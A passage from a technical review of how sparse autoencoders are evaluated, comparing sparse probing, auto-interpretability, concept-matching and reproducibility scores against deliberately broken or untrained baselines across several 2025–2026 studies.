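Sparse probing's good result depends on how SynthSAEBench is built. Every feature is a single direction, and every concept in the tasks is one feature or a short logical combination of features. Chanin also assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. The benchmark's trees suit Matryoshka SAEs unusually well, which benefits any score that also favours them. If concepts in a language model are diffuse, or if the benchmark favours the wrong designs, the correlations could be quite different.

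Some of these results change with the data. For features outside the dictionary, the correlation between sparse probing and MCC should be near zero. It was 0.23 on the standard data with the deliberately damaged SAEs included, but rose to 0.73 when features were active 1.5 times as often, because other latents then indicate when these features are active.

SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variations of the data. Chanin counts this heavily against SCR, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the variation is weaker evidence against SCR than it looks.

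### Do the audit and the frozen baselines agree?

Chanin also scored two deliberately broken SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. One is a public SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so each latent adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other has random weights, with a threshold chosen to give the same L0 as the first.

| | Probing, five latents | Auto-interpretability | Causal editing |
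|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

On sparse probing, the random SAE keeps 68% of the trained one's margin over guessing, close to the 66% that the frozen encoder kept on the same layer in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Chanin warns that someone could mistake such a score for that of a weak but meaningful SAE.

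The SAE with the shuffled decoder can't reconstruct anything, but its probing and auto-interpretability scores don't drop, because they depend only on the encoder. With a random encoder, the auto-interpretability score drops in both studies. In the audit it falls to 0.694, close to the 71% that a judge can get by always answering "no".

Causal editing looks better in the audit, but the audit uses an easier test. Its shuffled or random directions ruin the reconstruction, and therefore the model's answers. The frozen baselines are harder to beat because the other half of the SAE can adapt, and the soft-frozen decoder edited as well as a trained SAE.

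Chanin lists probing and auto-interpretability among the scores to report by default, whereas Korznikov's team says that such scores can't establish that features are meaningful. These positions are compatible, because a score can rank ordinary SAEs fairly well and still be high for a bad one. The correlation between probing and MCC comes from SAEs whose encoder and decoder were trained together, so those with good encoders usually had good directions too. With a frozen decoder, a good encoder no longer implies good directions, and the audit gives no evidence that the correlation would still hold.

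### Stable averages, unstable latents

Auto-interpretability has a further problem that an average over 1,000 latents hides. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They computed the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

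Redrawing only the example texts from the same collection gave an ICC for detection of 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, another open language model. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, so someone who uses auto-interpretability to pick a few latents for study is mostly picking by luck. Average scores hardly changed between draws, which is why Chanin could find so little noise in the same kind of score.

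Fuzzing, the score used in the main experiment on random transformers, was also sensitive to wording. When the team paraphrased the descriptions, fuzzing's ICC was 0.24 and 0.27 on the two models, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. A low ICC can also mean that the latents barely differ. The fuzzing scores of individual latents deserve little weight, though this doesn't undermine the averages for random transformers.

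A high average is also weak evidence of usefulness. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their auto-interpretability scores with how well their latents could steer the model's output. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means the two scores rank a pair of SAEs in the same order about 65% of the time. When the team kept only the latents with the strongest effect on the model's predictions, the correlation vanished.

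### Matching latents to labelled concepts

One way to interpret a score is to subtract what an untrained SAE would get. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do this for SAEs on image models. They used photographs that people had already labelled, including birds with 312 attributes such as a striped belly. Their matching procedure looks for a small group of latents that together mark an attribute:

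1. Choose the latent whose activity best fits the attribute.
2. Set aside the images on which that latent is active.
3. Choose the latent that best fits the attribute in the remaining images.
4. Stop after three latents, or earlier if the group's F1 no longer improves.

The group counts as active when any of its latents is active. MATCHScore is the group's F1 averaged over all attributes. Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by chance, so when comparing sizes, the team subtracts the MATCHScore of an untrained SAE of the same size.

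A latent can match "striped belly" only because striped birds tend to appear against similar backgrounds. To test for this, the team had an image generator change one attribute in each photograph and leave the rest alone. After filtering they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes from which the generator had removed an object. TAPAScore is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

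where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity, counted as on or off, of the latents matched to the attribute that was added, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute that was removed. If the first group switches on in 40% of pairs and the second switches off in 30%, the score is 0.7.

Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, on their own scores and three older ones.

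| Measure | What it measures | Result without training |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Fit between latents and labels | Drops clearly |
| TAPAScore | Response to a single edited attribute | Drops to near zero |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Barely changes |
| FMS | How well a trained predictor links latents to attributes | Barely changes on birds, drops on scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay similar in the latents | Drops for random activations, rises for the untrained SAE |

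MS and CKNNA probably fail for the same reason. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so an untrained SAE keeps similar images together, and a random latent responds to similar images, much as the frozen-encoder latent responded to sports teams. The comparison is slightly unfair to MS and FMS, which are designed for single latents, not for averages over a whole SAE.

A score can pass the null test and still be a poor guide to choosing between trained SAEs. On the bird pictures, larger TopK dictionaries had better matches but sharply lower TAPAScores. On the scenes, the correlation between the two scores across SAEs was about zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. Both scores also depend on the list of labels, as the chess and Othello scores did.

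### Agreement between training runs

Reproducibility can be measured without labels, but the result has to be compared with a chance level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of SAEs trained from different seeds with that of random dictionaries. After short training, reconstruction seemed to have converged, but decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement about when latents are active lagged behind.

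Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* quantifies the same pattern. On a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, SAE reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between runs kept climbing for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. The early stage is consistent with lazy training, but the later climb is not. On Pythia-410M, MMCS between runs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level.

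The larger multiple reflects a lower random level, not better agreement. For a dictionary of a few thousand latents, the random level is about 0.30 in the toy model's 128 dimensions but only about 0.11 in Pythia-410M's 1,024. An MMCS 4.5 times the Pythia level is about 0.5, well below 0.73. Reporting the score and its random level separately would avoid this confusion.

Liu also found that restarting dead latents during training raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score later fell below that of runs without restarts. Measuring agreement only at epoch 10 would have misleadingly indicated excellent reproducibility.

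In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* extended the comparison to the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues paired the latents of SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with those of one trained on 500 million. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. At 50 million tokens, many SAEBench scores were already close to their final values, and TPP barely changed with the amount of data.

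Even the 29% may overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs the team prints, the partners have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, in which case part of the agreement comes from the shared start.

The choice of training data also affected the scores. Training on unusually varied activations instead of a random sample raised auto-interpretability in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction generally got worse.

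Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. With suitable design choices, the one-to-one match between runs can reach about 0.80. Reproducibility therefore depends heavily on how long and how well the SAE is trained. Reproducibility also can't replace ground truth, because different runs can make the same mistake. Absorption lowers the training loss, for example, so training favors learning "mammal except pig" in every run.

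### Random latents as the comparison

A null can also come from inside the SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studies a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices. The inputs have known meanings, such as an option's strike price relative to the underlying asset's current price (its moneyness), so the researchers could list the concepts in advance. The usual procedure found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds.

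The researchers then replaced the values of the matched latents and measured how much the forecast changed. They did the same with randomly chosen latents from the same SAE, since changing almost any latent changes the forecast somewhat. Only the moneyness latents passed this test, changing the forecast 4.49 times as much as the random latents did. The other four families had no more effect than the random latents, even though linear probes could recover several of those concepts from the SAE's latents.

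This test is stricter than comparing with an untrained SAE, and it tests a different claim. A family fails if its latents matter no more than the average latent, even if the network uses them. If many latents carry moneyness, the random sample will include some of them, which makes the test harder to pass.

The strength of the intervention also affects how well random directions score. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests whether adding a dictionary direction to an astronomy model's activations can restore a readout that the researchers had disturbed. At the strength they fixed in advance, random directions of the same length recovered 13.4%, and all 15 SAE dictionaries did better. At higher strengths, random directions recovered up to 48%. Changing only the training seed moved an SAE's result by as much as 18.4 percentage points,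 more than the 13.4% that random directions recovered.
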